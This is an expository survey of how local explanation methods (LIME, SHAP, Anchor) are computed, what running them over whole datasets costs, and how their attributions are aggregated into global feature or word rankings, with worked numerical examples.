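# Building global explanations of a model from local ones: aggregation, representative points and computing cost

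## Local explanations, global explanations and how they are related

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a trained model turns inputs into outputs. A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for one input, for example why a bank's model rejected one loan application. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset or input distribution, for example which facts about applicants drive the bank model's decisions in general.

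Local and global explanations both usually treat the model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number, such as the probability that a message is spam. A dataset is a table with $n$ rows, one per data point, and $d$ columns, one per feature. A local explanation depends on $f$ and one row, while a global explanation depends on $f$ and the whole table. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) adds a level in between, where the explanation covers a chosen group of rows. The paper's models estimate the chance that a shot becomes a goal, and an analyst judging a player wants an explanation that covers that player's shots rather than a single shot or every shot in the league.

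A surrogate model (a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates a complex one) can be fitted to the outputs of $f$ everywhere to explain it globally in a single step. However, a simple model cannot match a complex one everywhere, and a user cannot easily tell where the imitation fails. Close to one input, $f$ is often much simpler. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) therefore describes a less direct approach, which is to understand single instances first, then groups of instances, and finally the whole model.

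### Three local methods

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to query it. For a text classifier it works like this:

1. Write the document as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Switching a one to zero means deleting that word.
2. Keep a random subset of the words, delete the rest, and query the model on what remains. Repeat many times (15,000 in some of the paper's experiments).
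3. Give each altered document $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original $x$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for $z$, by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$ while allowing at most $K$ words a non-zero weight.

Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks $K$ words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then computes their weights by ordinary least squares. These weights are the attributions, and each measures how much one feature contributed to one output.

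Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions of a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with high weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Explaining a single post therefore exposed a fault in the whole model, which is much of the appeal of building global explanations from local ones.

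SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its arithmetic from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP the players are the features. A coalition $S$ is a set of features treated as known while the others are treated as missing, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only $S$ is known. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

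$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction in front looks forbidding but has a simple meaning, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) spell out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*: if the features arrive in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

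For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features outside $S$ are missing and replaced by zero. Then $v(\emptyset) = v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. If feature 1 is added first, it contributes 0 and feature 2 then contributes 1. In the opposite order, feature 2 contributes 0 and feature 1 contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of $\tfrac12$. The two attributions add up to the difference between the model's output with both features known, 1, and its output with neither known, 0.

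That adding-up property always holds for exact SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution has it while also giving zero to missing features and never lowering a feature's attribution when its contribution to the model rises. Computing the values exactly requires evaluating $2^d$ coalitions of the $d$ features, which is usually too many beyond about 20 features. Their estimator Kernel SHAP samples coalitions and estimates the attributions with a weighted linear regression of the same form as LIME's. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives a coalition of size $s$ the weight $(d-1)/\big(\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)\big)$, which is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full.

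Anchor returns a rule instead of a list of weights. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) were worried that readers would apply a local explanation to inputs where it does not hold. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", and a reader who expects the same effect in a sentence containing "not good" will be wrong. An anchor is a condition under which the prediction almost always stays the same. For example, if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive" with probability at least $\tau$, which they set to 0.95, however the other words change. They call this probability the rule's precision, and they define its coverage as the share of inputs to which it applies. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and samples altered inputs until it can establish with confidence whether the precision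 is above or below $\tau$.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, use a one-word version that is easier to combine across documents. The word $w$ at position $i$ of document $d$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr\big[f(x) = f(d) \mid w \text{ stays at position } i \text{ of } x\big] \ge \tau,$$

where $x$ is a random alteration of $d$. Each word thus gets a probability, and after the threshold a yes or no. Unlike SHAP values, these probabilities do not add up to anything, and they carry no sign.

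### Background data and foreground data

All three methods rely on hiding part of the input, but most models cannot accept an input with gaps, so something has to fill them, and the choice affects the result. LIME deletes words from a text and greys out patches of an image. The Anchor paper describes replacing words with similar ones of the same part of speech, but the released code uses a cruder method by default. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) shows that the code in effect replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder with probability one half. On a favourable restaurant review, this procedure produced the anchor "great, not, bad, fine", with precision 0.97, but only 12% of the reviews contain all four words.

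For tables of numbers, SHAP usually computes $v(S)$ by keeping the known features of $x$, copying the missing ones from a row of the dataset, querying the model, and averaging the outputs over many such rows. The rows that supply the missing values are called the background data, and the rows whose outputs are being explained are called the foreground data. The same dataset often serves as both, but either can be reduced independently. For example, an analyst might explain 10,000 foreground points against a background of 100 rows.

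Every SHAP value is a comparison with the background. Take $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ again, and replace the all-zero background row with $(1, 0)$. Feature 1 now has the same value in the background as in the input, so revealing it changes nothing. It gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1. With both rows in the background, the attributions are $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, halfway between the two single-row answers. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP values for a background set are always the average of the SHAP values for each of its rows. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) also shows the effect of the background, using a model that adds up its inputs. Against an all-zero background, each attribution equals the feature's value. Against 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, each attribution is the feature's value minus its background average,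 so about 5 lower.

Copying values from other rows can also produce impossible inputs. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) describe a 35-year-old loan applicant whose record has one column for age and another for life stage. Keeping the age and copying the rest from a 63-year-old yields a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". When Kernel SHAP used such rows, it ranked life stage as the top driver of the decision, with an attribution of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations consistent with the data, the attribution for life stage was exactly zero and age ranked first. They computed every value exactly, over all coalitions and all background rows, so sampling noise did not cause the difference.

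The first answer is still useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the life-stage column at all, because the impossible rows separate two columns that always vary together in real data. The second answer is better for someone who wants to know which facts about the applicant mattered. The general version of the second approach is to condition on the known features, so that the stand-in values fit them. This requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate carry over into the attributions. By default, Kernel SHAP ignores the dependence and draws missing values from the data as a whole.

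### The explanation matrix

Running a local method on every foreground point and stacking the results gives what Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation matrix. It has one row per data point and one column per feature, and each cell holds the attribution of that feature for that point. They store absolute values, but keeping the sign is more informative where the local method supplies one. For text, the columns are the words of the vocabulary, and most cells are empty because most documents contain only a small part of the vocabulary.

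Here is a small one for the product model $x_1 x_2$, with an all-zero background row and four foreground points.

| Foreground point | Model output | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A global explanation can summarise the columns using an aggregation function, which turns the many attributions for a feature into one global score. For SHAP, the common choice is the average of absolute values, according to *φ-Table* (2025). Here it gives both features a fair score of $\tfrac12$. A plain average gives both 0, which wrongly suggests that the model does not use them. The average of absolute values still does not show that the effect of $x_1$ reverses with the sign of $x_2$.

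This loss also occurs in real models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares local SHAP values with their average on 100 sentences. The features are components of a model's internal activity, and the test is to switch a feature off and observe the effect. Local values predicted the direction of the effect better than the average did. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison covered only features active in the sentence, so averaging mostly lost information about direction.

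Another approach is to keep a few rows and show them whole. In the table, the first two rows show both patterns. The data points behind such rows are representative instances, each standing for many others. LIME selects them with submodular pick, a procedure that searches for rows that together cover the important columns.

One can also merge rows into groups and describe each group. Grouping by attribution puts $(1,1)$ with $(-1,-1)$ and the two mixed-sign points with each other, which shows the model's rule that matching signs push the output up and opposite signs push it down. Grouping by input similarity would probably miss this, because $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are far apart as inputs. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, cluster data points by feature importance for much the same reason. Cavus and colleagues instead fix the groups in advance, by player or team.

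Some global methods do not build the matrix of local explanations. SAGE, for example, estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's accuracy across the dataset without finishing a local explanation for any row.

### Estimation error and fidelity

"Accurate" can mean two different things for an explanation, and papers on making explanations cheaper mostly measure only one of them.

Estimation error is the difference between an explanation computed on a sample of the data and the same explanation computed on all of it. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, write it for a local explanation $g$ as $\lVert g(x; f, \text{full data}) - g(x; f, \text{sample}) \rVert$. They define it the same way for a global explanation, which they take to be the average of the local ones. In the two-row background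 above, the full explanation was $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$. An analyst who kept only the all-zero row to save time would get $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, an error of $\tfrac14$ per feature, and would miss that feature 2 ranks first. Baniecki and colleagues warn that random sampling can change importance rankings in practice too.

Fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the model does, is harder to measure because nobody has the correct explanation of a complex model to compare against. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on models simple enough to read, which used at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered over 90% of the features the models used. This is good evidence of fidelity, but recall does not measure whether the weights are the right size. For models too complex to read, researchers alter the input and compare the change in output with the change the attributions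 predict. The average squared difference between the two is a standard score called infidelity. The score depends on which alterations researchers try, and many alterations produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on.

An explanation with no estimation error can still have poor fidelity. Amoukou and Brunel consider a model that uses features $x_1$ and $x_2$ when a sixth feature is zero or below, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ when it is above zero. For an input whose sixth feature is zero or below, the exact SHAP values of $x_3$ and $x_4$ are generally still nonzero, even if all features are independent.

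In a smaller version of this example, a model returns $a$ when a switch $s$ is negative and $b$ when it is positive. The input has $s = -1$, $a = 4$ and $b = 4$, so the output is 4 and comes entirely from $a$. The background has two rows, both with $a = b = 0$, one with $s = -1$ and one with $s = 1$. The exact SHAP values are 3 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $s$. Feature $b$ gets a value of 1 because in half of the orders it is added before $s$, while $s$ still takes its background values, and one of the two background rows makes the model return $b$. Yet changing $b$ in the actual input would leave the output at 4.

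Now drop the background row with $s = 1$. The SHAP values become 4 for $a$ and 0 for the others. Measured against the full computation this is an error of 1 on two features, and it is also the better description of what the model did with this input. (That was luck: keeping the other row instead gives 2 for $a$ and 2 for $b$.)

It is debatable whether the exact answer is wrong. Sarpong and Commey hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices behind it, and the 1 for $b$ is correct as a comparison with the background. Amoukou and Brunel reply, in effect, that people read local explanations as accounts of which inputs the model used here, so crediting $b$ is a mistake for that purpose. Their point matters more to anyone who acts on the explanation. Using more background rows and more coalitions will bring an estimate closer to the exact SHAP values, but it won't fix this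 example, because the exact values themselves credit $b$.

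## The cost of explaining every data point

To fill an explanation matrix, an analyst runs the local method once for every row of the dataset, and most of the computing time usually goes on querying the model. For Kernel SHAP the queries are easy to count. Estimating $v(S)$ for one foreground point and one coalition takes one query for each of the $m$ background rows. Doing this for $K$ coalitions takes $Km$ queries, and doing it for $n$ foreground points takes $nKm$. If one query takes time $t$, then

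$$\text{total time} = n \times K \times m \times t.$$

The model with the switch, for example, had three features and therefore 8 coalitions. With two background rows, explaining its one input took 16 queries.

Suppose a bank wants to explain its loan model on a million past applications, with 2,000 coalitions per application and 100 background rows. That is $10^6 \times 2{,}000 \times 100 = 2 \times 10^{11}$ queries. A model that processes a million queries a second would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. At ten thousand queries a second, the same job would take about 231 days.

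According to the documentation of the SHAP software package, Kernel SHAP by default re-evaluates a model with $d$ features $2d + 2{,}048$ times per prediction, which is 2,088 times for 20 features. Each re-evaluation runs the model on all $m$ background rows, so the number of queries is $m$ times larger. The documentation suggests using the full training set as background only for small problems, and a single reference row or a short summary of the data for larger ones. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from spectra, reports timings for Kernel SHAP with every training row as background. On the slowest of three models for a banknote dataset, it took 10,079 seconds, almost three hours. A global method that shuffles one feature at a time took less than 100 seconds on the same model.

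The formula fits other local methods with small changes. LIME uses no background rows, so $m = 1$ and $K$ is the number of altered inputs. The one-word version of Anchor tests each word of a document separately and keeps sampling until it reaches a set confidence level, so $K$ varies by document and grows with length. The formula leaves out the work of generating altered inputs and fitting the regression, so it gives a lower bound. This omission matters for Anchor because a second language model has to fill in the masked words.

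### Why coalitions are sampled

An exact SHAP value for a model with $d$ features depends on $2^d$ coalitions, or about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran the standard enumeration algorithm on small neural networks with 100 background rows. The algorithm ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor with more than $2^{20}$ coalitions.

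A better algorithm can avoid enumeration for some models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that exact SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees if the features are independent. It also proved that computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression.

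#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. The better-known class NP contains questions such as whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula. The #P version asks how many assignments do. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone with the count can see whether it is above zero. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in #P, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

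SHAP values can be used to count the inputs on which a model outputs 1. Suppose a model has $d$ yes/no features and outputs 0 or 1, and missing features are filled in by tossing fair coins. The SHAP values at $x$ add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average output over all $2^d$ inputs. One query gives $f(x)$, and subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from it gives $\mathbb{E}[f]$. Multiplying $\mathbb{E}[f]$ by $2^d$ then gives the count. For example, suppose $f$ outputs 1 exactly when $x_1$ is on and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is on. At $(1,1,1)$ the SHAP values add up to $\tfrac58$, so the average output is $1 - \tfrac58 = \tfrac38$, and the model outputs 1 on three of the eight inputs.

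A neural network can encode a logical formula, so a fast way to compute the network's SHAP values would also be a fast way to count the formula's solutions. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument to prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer and weights restricted to two values.

This argument depends on the coin tosses. With 100 stored background rows, computing the average output takes only 100 queries, so the sum of the SHAP values no longer gives a quantity that is hard to compute. The individual values can still be hard to compute with a small background. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves hardness results for several kinds of neural network even when a single reference input supplies all the missing values. Conditioning on the known features makes the problem harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues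 proved that this version is #P-hard on a plain table of data, even for models that just return one of their features.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues handles coalitions in groups, such as all those that include feature 3 and exclude feature 7. It uses a technique from neural network verification (proving that a network's outputs stay within limits) to compute upper and lower bounds on the output across each group. If the bounds are equal, the group needs no more work. Otherwise the algorithm splits the group on another feature. It computed exact values for a network with $2^{25}$ coalitions in 316 seconds. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it took 34 seconds to cover $2^{64}$ coalitions of image patches, because the output was the same across many of them. However, it could not produce tight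 bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

At 316 seconds per point, explaining a million points exactly would take ten years. Exact values for neural networks are therefore useful for checking an estimator on a few points, but anyone explaining a whole dataset has to sample. Sampling introduces random error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions.

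### Measured costs

The oldest timings are for LIME. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered inputs to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, which took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around 10 minutes. They point out that the time per explanation does not depend on the size of the dataset, which makes LIME practical for a single prediction. At those speeds, a million explanations would take up to 35 days for the forest and about 19 years for the image network. Hardware is much faster now, but the models people want to explain have also grown.

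*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated the computing time needed to explain a model that predicts kidney failure from 333 features, using data on 3,939 patients over 10,745 visits. The attributions had to be stable enough that repeated runs would differ by less than 1% of the size of the tenth-largest attribution. Model-agnostic sampling would have needed almost 2 CPU days for ordinary SHAP values and over 3 CPU years for interaction values, which measure the joint effect of each of the 55,278 pairs of features.

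Lundberg and colleagues arrived at 2 CPU days using a single background row, the average of the data. With 100 background rows, the formula gives 200 CPU days. They were proposing a faster algorithm for trees, so they had a reason to stress how slow the alternatives were. However, their figures count only the time spent evaluating the model, which understates how long the alternatives take.

Much of Anchor's running time came from inefficient code. Mor and colleagues ran the released version on 10,000 documents, which took almost two days, or about 17 seconds per document. After they optimised the code, the job took a little more than an hour. That was still too long for their purpose, which was to let a user explore a model interactively. Inefficient code can make a published runtime many times longer than the method requires, so query counts are a safer basis for comparison.

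When a model is slow to query, the problem returns at much smaller values of $n$. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect the answers of language models. The main experiment used 285 questions and 200 coalitions per question, with no background rows, so each model needed 57,000 queries. Five models and two follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1,425,000 queries, which would take more than 16 days at one query a second. The package default for 100 features is 2,248 coalitions, about 11 times the $K$ used here. The paper describes 200 as a compromise, precise enough to detect adjectives with large effects, which leaves the smaller effects uncertain.

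Large pretrained models for tables are also slow to explain. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds on average, in a comparison that excluded datasets with many features because they would have required too much computation.

### Spreading the work over many machines

Each point can be explained independently, so the work is easy to divide between processors. *Scalable Computation of Shapley Additive Explanations* (Le Page, Dionysio and Boehm, 2025) presents a version of SHAP built on Apache SystemDS, which runs machine learning programs on one computer or a cluster. The paper reports speedups over the standard Python package of up to 14 times on one machine and up to 35 times on eight.

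The method samples random feature orders instead of separate coalitions. It adds the features in the sampled order and then in reverse, which cancels some of the random error. Each output is used twice, as the value after adding one feature and the value before adding the next. One order and its reverse need about $2d$ coalitions, so $p$ orders with their reverses give $K = 2dp$.

One of their tests used US census data with 371 features, three random orders and 100 background rows. This gives $K = 2{,}226$, close to the bank example, so each point needs 222,600 queries. The Python package took over 20 minutes to explain 2,500 points, while the eight-machine cluster explained 15,000 in under 3 minutes. Runtime grew in proportion to the number of points, so a million would take the package more than five days and the cluster less than three and a half hours.

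The model in that test was linear, so each query took little more than one matrix-vector multiplication. Le Page and colleagues chose it to isolate the overhead of the SHAP software, although linear models can be explained without sampling. Their single-machine speedup came from using the processor's cores in parallel and from preparing the coalitions and background rows once for all points. The number of model queries stayed the same. Distributing a small job across machines can be slower than running it on one, because starting the cluster software takes about 20 seconds. With logistic regression on a smaller dataset, eight machines were faster than one only from around 15,000 points.

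They also measured how much accuracy is lost with fewer orders and background rows. As a reference, they ran the Python package on 50 census points with 500 orders and 1,000 background rows, which took six hours and, by the formula, 18.6 billion queries. With 10 orders and 100 rows, a 500th of the work, their method had a mean squared error of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, or a typical error of 0.005, when the largest attributions were around 0.7. This error is averaged over all 371 features, and many of them probably have attributions near zero, so the error on the important features may well be larger. Even so, the result suggests that the reference run used far more orders and rows than most users need.

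The same approach extends to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected in a network. Their features can be the connections, and a single prediction may depend on a very large number of them. *DistShap* (Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad, 2025) splits the work of explaining such predictions, including the final regression, across up to 128 graphics processors.

Using more machines shortens the wait, but someone still pays for every query. The remedies in the table reduce the number of queries instead.

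| Factor | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|
| $n$, points explained | Explain a sample of the dataset |
| $m$, background rows | Use a random sample, or a compressed set chosen to resemble the full data |
| $K$, coalitions per point | Stop sampling once the answer is clear enough; for tree models, compute exact values from the structure of the tree |
| $K \times m$ together | Train a second model to predict the attributions directly (amortization) |
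| $n \times K$ together | Estimate the global score from coalitions spread over many points, without finishing any local explanation |

The table does not include averaging the matrix, grouping its rows or choosing representative instances with submodular pick. All three start from existing local explanations, so they make the result easier to read but do not reduce the computation needed to produce it.

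## Averaging local attributions into one score per feature

Once the explanation matrix is filled in, reducing each column to one score takes almost no extra computing. The choice of aggregation function can change which features rank highest, even between two reasonable functions. Some people use the ranking to drop the lowest-scoring features, but a low average is weaker evidence for doing that than it looks.

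### Signed and absolute averages

Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the attribution of feature $j$ at data point $i$. The two simplest aggregation functions are the signed mean and the mean absolute value:

$$\text{signed}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{ij}, \qquad \text{absolute}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|.$$

In the explanation matrix for the product model $x_1 x_2$, each feature had an attribution of +0.5 on half the points and −0.5 on the rest. Its mean attribution was therefore 0, while its mean absolute attribution was 0.5.

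SHAP values cancel this way by construction when the same dataset serves as foreground and background. At each point, they add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background. These differences average to zero over the dataset, so the features' signed means must add up to zero. In a linear model, each feature's signed mean is itself zero, because a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. Signed means are therefore mainly useful when the foreground differs from the background, for example when an analyst compares one player's shots with the whole league's.

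Scientists use the mean absolute SHAP value in several ways. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) computes it on held-out data for three models and combines the three feature rankings into one. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists other uses, including a wastewater treatment study that picked the top 4 of 32 features for a closer look. It also lists a study predicting alcohol misuse from brain images, which counted a feature as significant if its score was at least twice the average.

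Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it discards the direction of a feature's effect. It also keeps random errors from cancelling, so noisy attributions inflate the score. The score measures how much a feature moves the model's output, whereas SAGE measures how much the feature makes the output more accurate.

The average also mixes up how large an effect is and how often it occurs. A feature with an attribution of size 0.1 for everyone gets the same score as a feature with an attribution of size 10 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else. In a model that predicts the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features, Lundberg and colleagues found that many medical tests had little effect on the predicted risk for most people but a very large effect for a few. These rare effects always raised the predicted risk, presumably because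 an abnormal test result can signal an early death but rarely an unusually long life. A bar chart of mean absolute values hides the size, frequency and direction of such effects. Lundberg and colleagues show all three by drawing one dot per person for each feature, placed by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value.

*φ-Table* keeps the single score but adds a second number for direction. The method picks the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's outputs from them. It reports each feature's coefficient next to its score, along with a measure of how well the regression matches the model.

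The two numbers can rank features differently. Take the model $f = 3x_1^2 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is independently −1 or 1. The SHAP values of $x_1$ are 1, −2 and 1, so their mean absolute value is $\tfrac43$. For $x_2$ the mean is 1. The regression coefficient of $x_1$ is 0, because the output rises equally on both sides of zero, and the coefficient of $x_2$ is 1. The reader can tell that the coefficients leave out most of the model because the regression explains only a third of the variation in the model's output.

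### Scoring words

Unlike features in a table, which have a value in every row, most words are absent from most documents. The choice of aggregation function therefore determines how much a word's global score increases with the number of documents that contain it.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues scored each word by the square root of its summed LIME weights:

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |W_{ij}|},$$

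where $W_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ in document $i$. The square root does not change the ranking. It shrinks large totals, which matters for submodular pick because that procedure adds up the scores of several words. Dividing by the number of documents would not change the ranking either. A mean absolute SHAP value taken over all documents, with zeros for absent words, therefore has the same weakness as a plain sum: a common word can reach the top by collecting a little credit in thousands of places.

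van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, proposed two alternatives. The first divides the sum of absolute weights by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero weight. This removes the advantage of common words, but it assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for one class and irrelevant in documents of other classes gets a mediocre average.

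Their second alternative looks at how a word's importance is spread over the classes, using entropy, a measure that is zero when everything falls in one class and highest when the spread is even. It works as follows:

1. Compute the square-root score of word $j$ separately for the documents that the model puts in each class.
2. Divide by the total, which gives shares $p_{cj}$ that add up to 1 over the classes $c$.
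3. Compute the entropy $H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}$.
4. Multiply the overall square-root score by $1 - (H_j - H_{\min})/(H_{\max} - H_{\min})$, where the minimum and maximum are taken over all words.

Suppose there are two classes, and the word "the" has a summed weight of 9 in each. Its overall score is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, but its importance is split evenly between the classes, so its multiplier of 0 reduces the score to 0. If "goalie" has a summed weight of 16, all in one class, its multiplier is 1 and it keeps its score of $\sqrt{16} = 4$.

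Anchor needs a slightly different treatment because each occurrence of a word either is an anchor or is not. Within the documents of one class, Mor and colleagues count the occurrences of word $w$ that are anchors, $A^+(w)$, and those that are not, $A^-(w)$. The square-root score becomes $\sqrt{A^+(w)}$ and the average becomes $A^+(w)/(A^+(w) + A^-(w))$. They also tried the entropy version, but anchors for a given word mostly occur in a single class, so the multiplier differs little between words.

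Their own function starts from the assumption that some anchors are mistakes. A share $\alpha$ of the anchors are genuine, and the words at those positions follow an unknown distribution $q$. The words at the mistaken anchors follow the same distribution $p$ as ordinary non-anchor words. A word's share of all anchors is then $\alpha q(w) + (1-\alpha)p(w)$. Its share of all non-anchors gives an estimate of $p(w)$, and solving for $q$ gives the score:

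$$q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}.$$

Consider a collection with only three words. "The" is an anchor in 40 of its 1,000 occurrences, "refund" in 30 of 50, and "narrower" in its only occurrence. That makes 71 anchors and 980 non-anchors. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are:

| Word | Anchors / occurrences | Square root | Average | Probabilistic |
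|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 / 1,000 | **6.3** | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| refund | 30 / 50 | 5.5 | 0.60 | **0.82** |
| narrower | 1 / 1 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.03 |

Each function ranks a different word first. With the square root, the top word is "the", which is rarely an anchor but occurs so often that its anchors add up. With the average, it is "narrower", based on a single occurrence. With the probabilistic score, it is "refund", the only one of the three with both a high rate of anchors and enough occurrences to make that rate reliable. "The" supplies 56% of the anchors but 98% of the non-anchors, so the subtraction removes most of its credit.

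The result depends on $\alpha$, whose true value is unknown. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the word "the" would score below zero and rank last. Mor and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If the formula gives negative scores, they smooth all the scores to make them positive without changing their order.

### Testing a ranking by deleting words

Both groups used versions of a test called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, to find out which function ranks words best. Samek and colleagues devised it to check heatmaps that show which parts of an input led a neural network to its classification. The tester removes the highest-ranked features first and measures how quickly the model's score drops. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the test uses only the ranking of the attributions, not their sizes.

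For a list of $k$ words, Mor and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AOPC}^k = \frac{1}{k+1}\;\underset{d}{\text{avg}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\hat f(d) - \hat f(d^{\,i})\big],$$

where $\hat f(d)$ is the probability that the model gives to the class in question, and $d^{\,i}$ is document $d$ without the top $i$ words. If deleting the first word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and deleting the second lowers it to 0.5, the drops are 0.3 and 0.4, and the document's score is $0.7/3 \approx 0.23$. The divisor is three because the intact document also counts, with a drop of zero.

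van der Linden and colleagues tested LIME explanations on two tasks. The first was to sort 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into positive and negative, which they did with an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, at 85% accuracy. The second was to sort about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, which they did with a convolutional network at around 75% accuracy. On both tasks the square-root score did only slightly better than deleting words at random, and its first few deletions did no better at all. The average and entropy versions did clearly better. The average was slightly ahead on the sentences and the entropy version was ahead on the newsgroups, where a word can matter for one topic and be irrelevant to the other nineteen.

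Mor and colleagues used two collections of tweets, sorted by sentiment, and two of Amazon reviews, sorted into spam and non-spam. Each document had at most 200 characters, and the test sets held between 3,000 and 12,500 documents. They report results for the language model DeBERTa and say that the results for BERT and logistic regression were consistent with these. With lists of up to 20 words, the average did worst. The probabilistic score's curve was steepest at the start, but the square-root and entropy versions did about as well overall.

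The average beat the square root in one study and lost to it in the other, probably because the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues deleted the same number of words from every document, choosing each document's highest-ranked words from the global ranking. Mor and colleagues deleted only the words on the short global list, so documents containing none of them were unchanged. If "narrower" occurs in one document out of 10,000, deleting it can change the average probability by at most 0.0001, however decisive it was in that document. A function that favours rare words will therefore do badly on this second test. That is reasonable if the aim is a short list for a user to read, but the result is weak evidence of how well the average ranks the remaining words. The local method may also matter, because LIME can give small weights to many unimportant words, and these add up, while Anchor's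 threshold turns most of them into zeros.
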